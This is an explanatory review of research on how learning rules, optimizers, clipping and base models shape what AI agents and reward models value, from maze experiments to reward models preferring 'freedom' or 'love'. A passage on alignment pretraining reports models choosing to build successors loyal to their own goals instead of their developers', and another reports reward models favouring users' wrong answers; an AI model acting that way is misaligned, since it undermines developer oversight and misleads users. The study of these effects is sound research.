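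Values from the first stage of training often survived the second. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross came to value crosses, but it still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither was rewarded in the second stage. An early value could also hinder a later one. When an agent had first trained on a red object of another shape, training on a red cross strengthened its preference for red, and it valued crosses much less than an agent that had trained on the red cross from the start. The order of two goals made a clear difference only when they shared a feature.

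### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a small mathematical model, which they call *latent policy gradients*. It replaces a network of 4.8 million weights with ten hidden numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training would change them. The value of an object is

$$V = \phi \cdot S w$$

where φ is a list of ten ones and zeros that records the object's colour and shape, and w is the list of hidden numbers, which training changes. S is the *saliency matrix*, a fixed table of how strongly the agent learns about each feature and how far learning about one feature spills over to others. S represents the learner's bias, and the sequence of goals represents the influence of the reward.

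If the goal is the only object in the maze, the model's probability of reaching it is P = e^V/(1 + e^V). Training gradually raises P plus a small bonus for remaining uncertain, which PPO also uses to keep an agent exploring. A number τ sets the size of this bonus. The direction and size of each change to w is then

$$(1 - \tau V)\; P(1 - P)\; S^{T}\phi$$

The last term gives the direction of the change, and it involves only features linked to the goal. The middle term affects the speed. The first term shrinks to zero as V approaches 1/τ, so learning stops there. This target has the same function as λ in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Once the agent has fully learned a goal, the new weights are

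$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{1/\tau - V_{\text{old}}}{\lVert S^{T}\phi \rVert^{2}}\; S^{T}\phi$$

As a simple example, suppose that learning about one feature never affects another, so S has nonzero entries only on its diagonal. These entries are 2 for every shape and 1 for every colour. All the weights start at zero, and the target value is 5.

The agent first trains on a red cross, whose value starts at 0, 5 below the target. S^Tφ is 2 for the cross and 1 for red, so its squared length is 2² + 1² = 5. The fraction is 5/5 = 1, and the weights become 2 for the cross and 1 for red. Multiplying these weights by S again gives values of 2 × 2 = 4 for the cross and 1 × 1 = 1 for red. The shape has twice the saliency of the colour but ends with four times the value, because the agent applies S both when it learns and when it chooses.

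The agent now trains on a blue cross. The cross already contributes 4, so the object is only 1 short of the target. The fraction is 1/5, or 0.2, which adds 0.4 to the weight for the cross and 0.2 to the weight for blue. The value of the cross rises to 4.8, while blue reaches only 0.2, compared with 1 if the agent had trained on the blue cross alone. This is the blocking effect that Kamin found in rats, here in an artificial agent. The table also shows two other possible second stages.

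| Training | Cross | Ring | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross, then blue cross | 4.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 4 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Red cross, then blue ring | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Red keeps its value of 1 while the agent trains on blue crosses because that stage doesn't change its weight, which is why early values persist in the model. In the third row, the ring ends at 3.2 instead of 4, so a shared colour limits the value a new shape gains, but much less than a shared shape limits the value of a new colour. In the last row, the two goals have nothing in common, and reversing their order would give the same values.

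A distractor changes what the agent values because the agent also learns to avoid the distractor's features. Suppose the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a blue cross. The model then raises the weight for red and lowers the weight for blue. The weight for the cross shape rises less than it would without the distractor, because going to a cross no longer ensures a reward. Experience can shift value from a salient feature to a less salient one, as the trials with a light and no food shifted value from the light to the tone.

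### How well the model predicts

The full model has 57 adjustable numbers: the 55 entries of S, τ, and a common starting value for the weights. Brown and Young fitted them to the observed choices of all 298 agents together. They scored the predictions by their distance from the observed choices, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Prediction method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Even odds for every outcome | 0.368 |
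| Only the last stage of training | 0.204 |
| S without spillover between features | 0.177 |
| All stages, ignoring their order | 0.153 |
| Full model | 0.151 |
| Best possible fit with a separate set of feature values for each agent | 0.125 |

The last row is the limit on how well any method can predict choices if it treats an object's value as the sum of its features' values. Calculating this limit requires each agent's actual choices. The full model covers 89% of the distance from even odds to the limit. It identified the preferred object in 79% of clear cases, excluding trials in which the agent reached neither object. When Brown and Young fitted the model to agents with a single goal, it still predicted the choices of agents with two goals far better than even odds.

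Earlier goals matter, since the error rises to 0.204 if the model ignores them. Their order matters much less, since ignoring it raises the error by only 0.002. Blocking therefore explains only a small part of the differences between these agents, although it does occur in them. None of the alternative models gives every feature the same saliency, which would have been the most direct way to measure how much the learner's bias contributes.

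The fitted numbers also show that shape is stronger than colour only on average. Brown and Young calculate a strength for each feature from S. Among the features the agents trained on, the cross has a strength of 8.9, the ring and the plus 6.1 each, blue 4.8, red 4.5, the diamond 3.5 and black 1.6. Red and blue are therefore stronger than the diamond, which is consistent with the agent's preference for red things after training on a red diamond. These strengths are specific to the small drawings used, and a bolder diamond might well have had a higher one.

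Suppose an agent has trained only on red crosses and now has to choose between a blue cross and a red ring. With the published values of S, τ and the starting weights, the model's formula gives about a 58% chance that the agent reaches the blue cross first, 9% for the red ring and 33% for neither. The reward treated crosses and red things alike, so the gap of 49 percentage points between the cross and the ring comes from the learner's bias. The chance of reaching neither is high because each object lacks one familiar feature, which weakens the agent's pursuit of it.

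### Why the studies disagree about colour and shape

Brown and Young attribute the strong influence of shape to their convolutional network. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, had found that networks trained on a large collection of photographs grouped objects by shape more than by colour. But the agents of Langosco and of Ramanauskas and Şimşek also had convolutional networks, so the architecture can't be the whole reason. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) reports the opposite preference in image classifiers. Three quite different kinds of network, one of them convolutional, relied mostly on colour when colour, shape, size and orientation predicted the right answer equally well in images of simple figures.

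The details of the mazes are a more likely explanation. In the original experiment, an object was often only a few coloured pixels, so agents had almost no shape to learn. The simplified maze made shapes visible, but its yellow goal appeared in two colour grids, while the red and green test lines appeared in only one each. Some agents could therefore see a test line only faintly or not at all, so their choice of the gem is weak evidence of how they would weigh shape against colour if they could see both. In Brown and Young's mazes, red, green and blue each appeared in a single grid, so agents never had two equally good grids to choose between for a colour.

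It isn't possible to say how much each of the other differences contributed, because nobody has yet varied them one at a time. One group used textured, black and grey backgrounds, and the textures favoured some grids over others. It also compared a line with a gem, while Brown and Young used six shapes. Some of those shapes were much stronger than others, so a study that trained on diamonds could have concluded that agents favour colour over shape. The mazes differed in size and in whether they had dead ends, and the convolutional networks differed in design.

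### One seed, one network and one kind of outcome

Brown and Young trained each sequence of goals with only one seed. They argue that using many similar sequences serves a similar purpose to using several seeds, because an average over dozens of agents doesn't depend on any one of them. This is reasonable for broad patterns such as the strength of the cross, provided that the seed varied between sequences. If all the agents had started from the same random weights, a peculiarity of those weights could look like a general bias. Individual comparisons, such as between the agents trained on a red cross and those trained on a red diamond, are less reliable. Ritter and colleagues found that the strength of the shape preference varied greatly between networks of the same design with different seeds, and even during the training of a single network.

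The error that the model doesn't explain is also hard to interpret without more seeds. It could come from chance differences between agents or from real effects of training that the model leaves out. Training several agents on each sequence would distinguish the two, and would take only modest compute for mazes of this size.

All 298 agents used PPO and the same small convolutional network, so the study can't separate the effect of the learning rule from that of the architecture. Brown and Young suggest trying methods that learn the value of each action instead of adjusting the policy directly. They also point to evidence from other networks that much longer training can overcome an early reliance on easy features. If that holds for these agents, both the saliencies and the persistence of early values might fade with longer training.

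Neither study tests for a selective association, because each uses only one kind of outcome, a reward for arriving. S, like the Rescorla–Wagner rule, has no number for a particular pairing of feature and outcome. An experiment like Garcia and Koelling's would need a second outcome, such as a penalty for touching an object. Experimenters would train some agents to approach a red cross and others to avoid it, then test crosses and red things separately. If the first group responded to shape and the second to colour, no single S could fit both groups.

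## Random rewards, optimizers and the influence of the learning rule

To isolate the influence of the learning rule, an experimenter has to change the rule while keeping the reward, data and architecture fixed. Researchers have rarely done this with an agent's values. They have done it more often with skills and habits, where some of the most surprising results came from rewards that carried no information.

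### Better mathematics from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with several different rewards. Each reward gave an answer either 1 or 0. The model began with 49.4% accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test of 500 problems, and these were the gains after 300 training steps:

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
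|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| The same, but only on problems where that answer was wrong | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin flip) | 21.4 |
| Any answer written inside a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so whatever improved the model's score must have come from its pretraining, the training procedure or the way the score was measured. The starting model clearly mattered, because random and wrong rewards did little for Llama models from Meta and OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, and made some of them worse.

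Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to the Qwen model's habit of writing Python code. Before the reward stage, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. It was right 61% of the time when it wrote code and 28% when it didn't. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in more than 90% of its answers. One of the OLMo models already wrote code 98% of the time, but its code was bad, and it did better when it answered in plain language.

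To test whether the coding habit affected accuracy, the experimenters made each model begin its answer with a statement that it would use Python. The Qwen model's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, while one Llama model's fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. But coding can't explain all of the Qwen model's improvement from training. When only wrong answers without Python earned a reward, it still gained as much on MATH-500 as it had with the original reward for wrong answers.

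### How clipping can favour likely answers

The models learned by *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models on problems with checkable answers. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, 16 in this case. GRPO then compares each answer's reward with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and A_i is its *advantage*. If 4 of the 16 answers earn a reward, each of those has an advantage of about 1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. GRPO raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer with a positive advantage, and lowers it in an answer with a negative one. Under random rewards, every answer's advantage is zero on average. If most of the rewarded answers happen to be correct, most of the penalised ones are too, so the correctness of the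 rewarded answers can't explain why random rewards help.

The asymmetry that Shao and colleagues proposed comes from *clipping*, a safeguard that GRPO takes from PPO. The algorithm makes several small updates from one batch of answers, and clipping keeps the model from moving too far before it writes new ones. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. GRPO maximises

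$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\, A\big)$$

The clip function replaces any ρ below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ρ above 1.2 with 1.2. A rewarded token therefore gets no further push upwards once its probability has risen by 20%, and a penalised token gets no further push downwards once its probability has fallen by 20%. The limits affect common and rare tokens differently:

| Probability when the answer was written | Upward pushes stop at | Downward pushes stop at |
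|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1.02, which is impossible | 0.68 |
| 0.02 | 0.024 | 0.016 |

Clipping limits how far an update can lower a common token's probability but not how far it can raise it, so random rewards should raise that probability on average. A rare token's probability soon reaches the limit on increases. Over many updates, the model should come to rely more on what it already tended to write. This helps if those tendencies are good, as with Qwen's use of code, and otherwise has no effect or causes harm. In the experiments, the average probability of the model's tokens rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it.

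*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the random-reward training with and without clipping, and found that accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of the Qwen model's tokens. Shao and colleagues, by contrast, had found no reliable gain without clipping, though they reported that such runs were erratic and that some improved by chance.

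Chen and colleagues also calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than the training runs, because random rewards push the unclipped part in inconsistent directions, and a much smaller push that always favours likely tokens could still add up over hundreds of steps.

The two groups agree that the Qwen model's answers became more predictable during training with clipping but not without it. Chen and colleagues found that the answers even became more varied without clipping. The reward, data and starting model were the same, so the learning rule caused the difference. The groups disagree about whether this effect also explains the better scores.

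### Memorised problems and low baselines

Another possibility is that the model had seen the test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It never did so on a test released after the model.

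Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. Correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model on these problems. Random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made it worse. The comparison with MATH-500 is imperfect because long sums differ from its problems in more than their novelty. But Shao and colleagues had seen something similar on competition problems from 2025, where the weak and spurious rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) locates layers through which this kind of training appears to switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

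The starting scores may also have been too low. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format lowered the untrained Qwen model's scores, and that much of the apparent gain from training only brought them back to their level without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained by reinforcement learning should at least beat the same model before training with a few worked examples in its prompt.

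Chen and colleagues reply that memorised problems can't be the whole explanation, because a version of Llama trained to imitate a stronger model also improved with random rewards. Without clipping, its score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps before training became unstable and collapsed. A smaller Qwen model, which may also have memorised problems, gained much less. But they also say that the models behind this Llama version show contamination on MATH-500, so it is not a clean counterexample.

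They suggest instead that random rewards do less damage to a strong model. Suppose that n of a group of G answers are correct. Perfect rewards would push towards the correct answers with a total strength, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, of

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

The same formula gives the average amount lost under random rewards. With 16 answers, this average falls from 4 when half are correct to 1.75 when 14 are correct, and the random variation around it also shrinks. This could explain why strong models train more steadily. It can't by itself explain why they improve, because the average amount lost equals the entire original push, leaving no net push toward correct answers.

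By February 2026, Shao and colleagues had revised their abstract to make clipping the main explanation, and warned that such gains may not reflect improved ability. The safest conclusions are that the model's earlier training mattered a great deal and that clipping can strengthen habits the reward doesn't favour.

None of these experiments measured values. Writing Python is a way of solving problems, and the Qwen model stopped doing it when the experimenters put the same questions in a different story. A value has to persist across such changes. Still, the results raise the possibility that a base model's existing leaning towards some value could grow in the same way, under a reward that doesn't depend on that value.

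### Optimizers and the solutions they reach

Clipping is one detail of a learning rule, but choosing a different optimizer changes every update. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the optimizer also affects which solution a network reaches, so engineers should not compare optimizers only by how quickly they reduce the network's error, as they usually do.

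Their argument starts from the fact that a neural network's error has many low points. Optimizers take different routes from the same starting weights, so they can stop at different low points, where the networks do equally well on the training data but behave differently elsewhere. If there were only one low point, every sensible optimizer would end there, and optimizers would differ only in speed. The optimizer therefore helps determine which solutions training can reach, among those the architecture can represent.

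They illustrate this with a small network that learned to recognise handwritten digits under three different scramblings of the pixels, one after another. They compared plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the slope of the error on small batches of examples, with two optimizers that rescale each step. AdamW rescales the step for each weight separately, while Shampoo also accounts for how changing one weight affects the slope for others. Over ten seeds with matched starting weights, the networks trained with Shampoo retained the earlier tasks best and stored what they had learned in fewer dimensions, which may have reduced interference between tasks.

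This could matter for values, because many of Brown and Young's agents kept an early preference through a second stage of training. If some optimizers overwrite earlier learning more than others, the choice of optimizer might affect which early values survive. Nobody has tested this in the mazes, and remembering how to classify a digit is very different from continuing to pursue a goal.

Pascanu and colleagues also describe an optimizer designed to produce networks that rely on a small number of large weights. It scales each update by the size of the weight, so weights near zero hardly move. They acknowledge that expressing the weights in a different form, without changing the optimizer, could have the same effect. The learning rule and the architecture are therefore hard to separate in artificial networks too, although a programmer knows which one has changed.

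### Muon and simplicity bias

*Simplicity bias* is a tendency to learn simpler solutions before more complex ones, or instead of them. Gradient descent has a well-studied form of this bias. Under certain conditions, a model trained with it learns the patterns in its data one at a time, starting with the strongest, so its solution becomes more complex in stages.

According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026), the optimizer Muon, which has quickly become popular because it trains networks fast, lacks this form of simplicity bias. Each adjustment to a layer's weights is a table of numbers that can be split into independent directions, each with its own size. Gradient descent moves furthest in the direction with the largest size, while Muon makes all the sizes approximately equal before taking the step.

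The effect is easiest to see in a simplified network with two layers and no nonlinear steps. Let *s* be the strength of a pattern in the data and σ how much of it the network has learned. Under gradient descent,

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = 2\sigma(s-\sigma)$$

The growth of σ depends on σ itself, so a pattern that gets ahead grows even faster. Under a simplified version of Muon,

$$\sigma(t) = \min(t^2,\, s)$$

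Every pattern then grows at the same rate until the network has learned it completely. Suppose one pattern has a strength of 4 and another a strength of 1, and gradient descent starts with 0.001 of each:

| Time | Gradient descent, strong pattern | Gradient descent, weak pattern | Simplified Muon, strong pattern | Simplified Muon, weak pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 4 | 1 |
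| 4 | 4.00 | 0.75 | 4 | 1 |

The units of time aren't comparable between the two optimizers, but we can compare the order in which they learn the patterns. At time 2, gradient descent has learned almost all of the strong pattern and 5% of the weak one. If training stopped there, the network would behave as though the weak pattern hardly existed. Simplified Muon finishes the weak pattern first, because there is less of it to learn.

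Dragutinović and colleagues used an experiment much like the red cross one to test whether this carries over to a more realistic network. They added one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit. The pixel's position depended on the digit, so every 3 had it in one place and every 7 in another. A network could therefore identify every digit correctly from the handwriting, the pixel, or both. They trained the same type of convolutional network on these images with SGD and with Muon.

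They then gave the networks images in which the two features disagreed, such as a handwritten 3 with the pixel that had always accompanied a 2. The SGD network relied on the handwriting for much longer during training and still favoured it at the end. The Muon network started using the pixel earlier and ended up favouring it. Both had trained on the same images and labels, so the preference depended on the optimizer.

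The result also depended on the pixel's brightness. When the networks were tested on digits without an added pixel, SGD had the better peak accuracy if the training pixel had been faint, but Muon overtook it as the pixel became brighter. SGD tends to learn the strongest feature first, so a bright pixel hinders it from learning the handwriting. Neither optimizer therefore has a fixed preference for handwriting or pixels. SGD seems to exaggerate differences in salience, while Muon reduces them. If the same holds in the mazes, changing the optimizer could alter how strongly crosses dominate colours, even if the drawings stay the same.

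A further experiment trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to continue sequences that moved around a circle of eight numbers in steps of a fixed size. The training data included forward steps of 1, 2 and 3, but backward steps of only 1 and 3. When trained with SGD, the network handled backward steps of 2 almost as well as forward steps of 2. It handled them poorly when trained with Muon, apparently because it had learned the different steps more separately and missed the rule they shared.

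These small networks learned from labelled examples or sequences, without rewards. The comparison with SGD is also of limited use for today's language models, since engineers have trouble keeping SGD stable in large training runs and normally use Adam or Muon. But in the digit experiment, changing only the learning rule changed which feature the network preferred.

### Earlier rewards and the speed of later learning

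Earlier rewards can affect a learner's starting point. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, tested whether they affect how fast a language model learns something new. The design comes from a 1967 experiment by Seligman and Steven Maier, in which one dog of each pair could end electric shocks by pressing a panel. The other dog received the same shocks, but its panel did nothing. Most of the dogs without control later failed to learn to escape a shock by jumping over a barrier.

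Schulz had identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, play a text game in which they chose A or B twice. One copy usually earned a reward for choosing B and then A. The other copy received the same rewards in the same order, regardless of what it chose. After 64 updates, both copies learned a new version of the game with different symbols and several possible target sequences.

The copies with control improved faster in all eight pairs, by an average of 4 percentage points of the expected reward. The copies without control learned about as fast as copies that had received no rewards in the first game, so the difference was mainly a benefit of control. But control also changed which choices the copies practised. Those with control chose B and then A almost every time, and that practice alone could have produced much of the benefit.

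The second experiment removed this difference. Schulz wrote out all the choices in advance, and both copies in each pair trained on the same choices and received the same number of rewards. One copy's rewards always followed B and then A, while the other's followed random sequences. On a new task with three options and three choices in a row, the first copy learned faster in all 16 pairs, by an average of 8.7 points.

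Schulz concludes that two models with the same evaluation scores could need different amounts of further training. This is an inference, since the copies' scores weren't equal. In the first experiment, the copies with control started behind on two of the four targets and still learned faster. In the second, they started about 3 points ahead. The first result supports the conclusion well, because anyone choosing the faster learner by its score on those two targets would have chosen the wrong copy. A simulation based on each copy's weights also predicted the advantage before the new training began. In the simulation, the advantage came from how strongly a training step changed the copy's answers, which a test of the answers alone wouldn't reveal.

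Schulz's results hint at a learning bias, not just faster learning in general, because the advantage was largest when the new target matched the sequence that had earned rewards before. In a repeat with other starting models, the advantage was small and uncertain when the target was the reverse sequence, but every copy had kept practising that sequence in a separate exercise, which complicates the comparison. Past reward may therefore become part of a learner's bias, much as earlier trials with the tone kept the light from gaining value. The evidence is limited to button games and two small models, and both copies eventually reached the same performance in the first experiment.

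### Few direct tests on values

Very few studies have changed only the optimizer or the training algorithm and then measured a model's values. *Value Drifts* (2025) comes close. It examines preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. During this stage, the model's values stayed close to those it had acquired from fine-tuning on example answers.

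The study suggests that the data may explain this finding, rather than a weakness in preference optimization as a way to change values. In two widely used collections of answer pairs, the preferred and rejected answers differed mostly in length, tone and style, and seldom in the position they took. An algorithm can't learn a value from comparisons that don't involve that value. The finding therefore doesn't establish how much the algorithm itself contributes.

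The mazes would allow a more direct test. Researchers could train one group of agents with Adam and another with Muon on the same sequences of goals, then fit a separate saliency matrix to each group. They could also turn off clipping, since the PPO algorithm that trained Brown and Young's agents uses it too. If the matrices differed consistently across several seeds per sequence, that would show that the learning rule had changed what the agents came to value.

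## Reward models that keep the values of their base model

An experimenter can change the base model instead of the optimizer and keep the training procedure fixed. If two base models learn from the same data and still differ afterwards, the difference comes from the base models or from chance. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports this experiment on reward models, which score the answers of other language models. A bias in a reward model can spread to other models, because its scores are used as the reward in their training.

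### How a reward model learns preferences

A language model writes far too many answers during reinforcement learning for people to judge them all. Developers therefore collect a limited number of comparisons, in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. They then train a reward model to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score r, and a formula called the Bradley–Terry model turns two scores into a prediction:

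$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

This is the Elo formula that Brown and Young used in their mazes, but on a different scale. If answer A leads by 1 point, the predicted chance that people prefer it is 73%. A 3-point lead raises that chance to 95%.

Each comparison pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 1 − P, where P is the probability that the reward model already gave to the preferred answer. If P is 0.27, the push is 0.73, and if P is 0.95, the push is 0.05. As in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the learner changes little when it already predicts the outcome.

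Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model rather than from random weights, replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that produces a single number. The base model's leanings are built in only in the sense that they are present before the reward model is trained on comparisons.

A reward model scores outputs but doesn't pursue goals, so its leanings become values only if a language model trained on its scores acquires them.

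### Scoring every possible one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten public reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2, including fragments of words, computer code and emoji. Scoring every token produces a complete ranking, so the results don't rely on a sample of answers that may not be typical.

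One developer trained two of the reward models on the same comparisons. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Llama to variants of "Freedom".

Christian and colleagues tested whether this was a general pattern, using a word list that psychologists had developed to measure two broad kinds of concern. *Agency* words relate to a person's own goals, such as freedom, success and ability. *Communion* words relate to bonds with other people, such as love, family and friendship. They tested ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, with 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

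When the question was about the best thing, the Llama group ranked agency words higher than the Gemma group did, and the Gemma group ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The group averages were about four tenths of a standard deviation apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), which researchers usually call a medium effect.

Like the crossed result in Garcia and Koelling's rats, the reversal helps rule out a general bias. Christian and colleagues found in 2025 that reward models overvalue common words. If the Gemma group simply gave high scores to words like "love" whatever the question, it would also have ranked them higher as answers to the question about the worst thing.

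Some other differences failed this test. On a second word list, the Llama group ranked words about authority higher both as the best thing and as the worst, and the Gemma group did the same with words about loyalty and sanctity. Those differences may therefore reflect how the models score the words more than what they treat as good. The difference on words about care did reverse, with the Gemma group ranking them higher as the best thing and lower as the worst.

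The leanings are also relative, because both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers. The Gemma group averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama group averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

A survey of public models can't establish the cause, because the models differed in training data, methods and size. Three of the four Gemma models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama models had more than 8 billion.

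### Tracing the difference to the pretrained models

If the reward models inherited the difference, their base models should show it too. Christian and colleagues computed how likely a small Gemma model and a small Llama model were to answer the same questions with each of 82 nouns. Llama favoured agency words as the best thing, Gemma favoured communion words, and the pattern reversed for the worst thing. This held for both the versions that Google and Meta had trained to follow instructions and the versions that had only been pretrained.

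A second method treats the difference between two language models as a reward. In theory, reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model turns the starting probabilities p into new probabilities q that are proportional to p·e^{βr}, where β sets how strongly the reward counts. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} + \text{constant}$$

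This makes it possible to take any two models and calculate the reward that would turn one into the other, even if nobody ever trained them that way. In practice, the ratio is dominated by junk. A meaningless token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a log ratio of 6.9, while a word that rises from 10% to 60% has only 1.8. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied each log ratio by the token's average probability in the two models:

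$$\frac{p(y) + q(y)}{2}\,\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The word now scores 0.63 and the junk token almost zero. To check the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "tradition", then compared it with the original. All ten words received the highest scores.

They then calculated the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Of more than 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion. The gap generally grew with model size but appeared at every size, so the unequal sizes in the survey are unlikely to explain the result.

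All 21 pairings used instruction-tuned models, and instruction tuning could have contributed to the difference. The evidence that the difference originates in pretraining comes mainly from the pretrained versions of the two small models.

### The same comparisons for different base models

For the controlled experiment, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-following versions of the same two small models. They used the same comparisons and settings for both models in each pair. Every 1,000 steps, they saved a copy of each model and ranked the whole vocabulary again.

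When the two reward models were trained on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection, the gap between them was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first few saved copies, then levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. On the words whose scores changed most, the two models moved closer together. The Gemma model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision".

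Further runs varied the source and number of comparisons. The source made little difference, but the number mattered:

| Base models compared | Number of comparisons | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | Remained, but tended to shrink with more data |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Mostly overcome |
| Qwen and either of the others | 106,000 | Remained |
| Llama and Gemma, with a regularised method | More than 630,000 | Remained large |

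The Qwen model leaned towards communion even more than Gemma did. During training on the Skywork comparisons, its distance from the others didn't shrink and may have grown. The figure of 100,000 comparisons therefore applies only to one pair of base models and one pair of values.

The last row comes from another group's reward models. Their method keeps the part of the base model that predicts text and penalises changes that would damage its ability to write. The penalty may also protect the base model's leanings, but nobody has checked by training the same models on the same 630,000 comparisons without it.

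Tens of thousands of human choices did not settle whether freedom or love deserves the higher score. One likely reason is underdetermination. Like the comparisons examined in *Value Drifts*, these choices may seldom involve a difference in values. Reward models that rank freedom and love differently can then predict the choices equally well, and each can keep the ranking it started with. It may also help explain why the gap stopped narrowing that a choice changes a model less as the model gets better at predicting it.

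The training method could be another reason. Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, a common way to save memory that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. This may preserve more of the base model than adjusting every weight would, but they didn't compare the two methods.

### Separating data, architecture and chance

Because the comparisons and settings were identical, the remaining gap can't come from the preference data. But the two base models, Llama and Gemma, learned from different text, have different architectures, split words into tokens differently and had different instruction training. The experiment doesn't isolate which of these differences produced the preference for freedom or love.

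In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the training text by pretraining language models with the same architecture and 6.9 billion parameters. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text plus about 1% invented documents in which AI systems behaved well in high-stakes situations. The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions, such as building a successor loyal to its developers' goals or one loyal to the model's own.

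The model trained on ordinary text chose the undesirable action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the added documents. On questions about situations the documents weren't written to cover, the rates were 40% and 6%. Both models then went through the same fine-tuning and preference training. When instructed afterward to be helpful, harmless and honest, they chose the undesirable action 34% and 9% of the time, respectively.

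Pretraining text alone can therefore produce a difference that survives later training. This makes text a plausible source of the difference between Llama and Gemma, but it doesn't rule out a role for architecture. Not all such effects last. A third model, trained on extra documents about AI systems behaving badly, was worse than the ordinary one before the later training but better afterwards.

Chance in pretraining also affects which answers a reward model prefers. For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in random seed. They then trained five reward models from each copy, all on the same comparisons. All 25 were about equally accurate on new comparisons of the same kind. But when two reward models from different copies each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Reward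 models from the same copy agreed more often.

A difference between two individual reward models could therefore be due to chance variation in pretraining. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that recurs across two families of models, but it could affect the exact size of the gap in the controlled experiment.

### Evidence beyond single words

People seldom want one-word answers, and 54 wordings of two questions cover few situations. Christian and colleagues had earlier searched for high-scoring answers of up to nine tokens and found similar patterns, but those answers are also very short. The 2026 study also didn't use its reward models to train language models, so we can only infer that a model trained with the Llama version would give people more individualistic advice.

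*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested newer reward models on questions with correct answers. Skywork had built two of these models with the same training procedure, one from an 8-billion-parameter Llama and the other from a Qwen of the same size. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the Llama version favored that answer 31% of the time and the Qwen version 24%, although each could identify the right answer when the user suggested nothing. A reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, also built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, favored the user's wrong answer 58% of the time. The later training therefore affected this tendency more than the base model did.

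The opposite was true of confidence. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favoured confident statements on questions they could answer and less confident ones on questions they couldn't. The correlation was 0.35 and 0.27 for the two Llama versions but only 0.18 for the Qwen version. A base model's influence thus depends on the trait, and the gap between freedom and love doesn't represent every trait.

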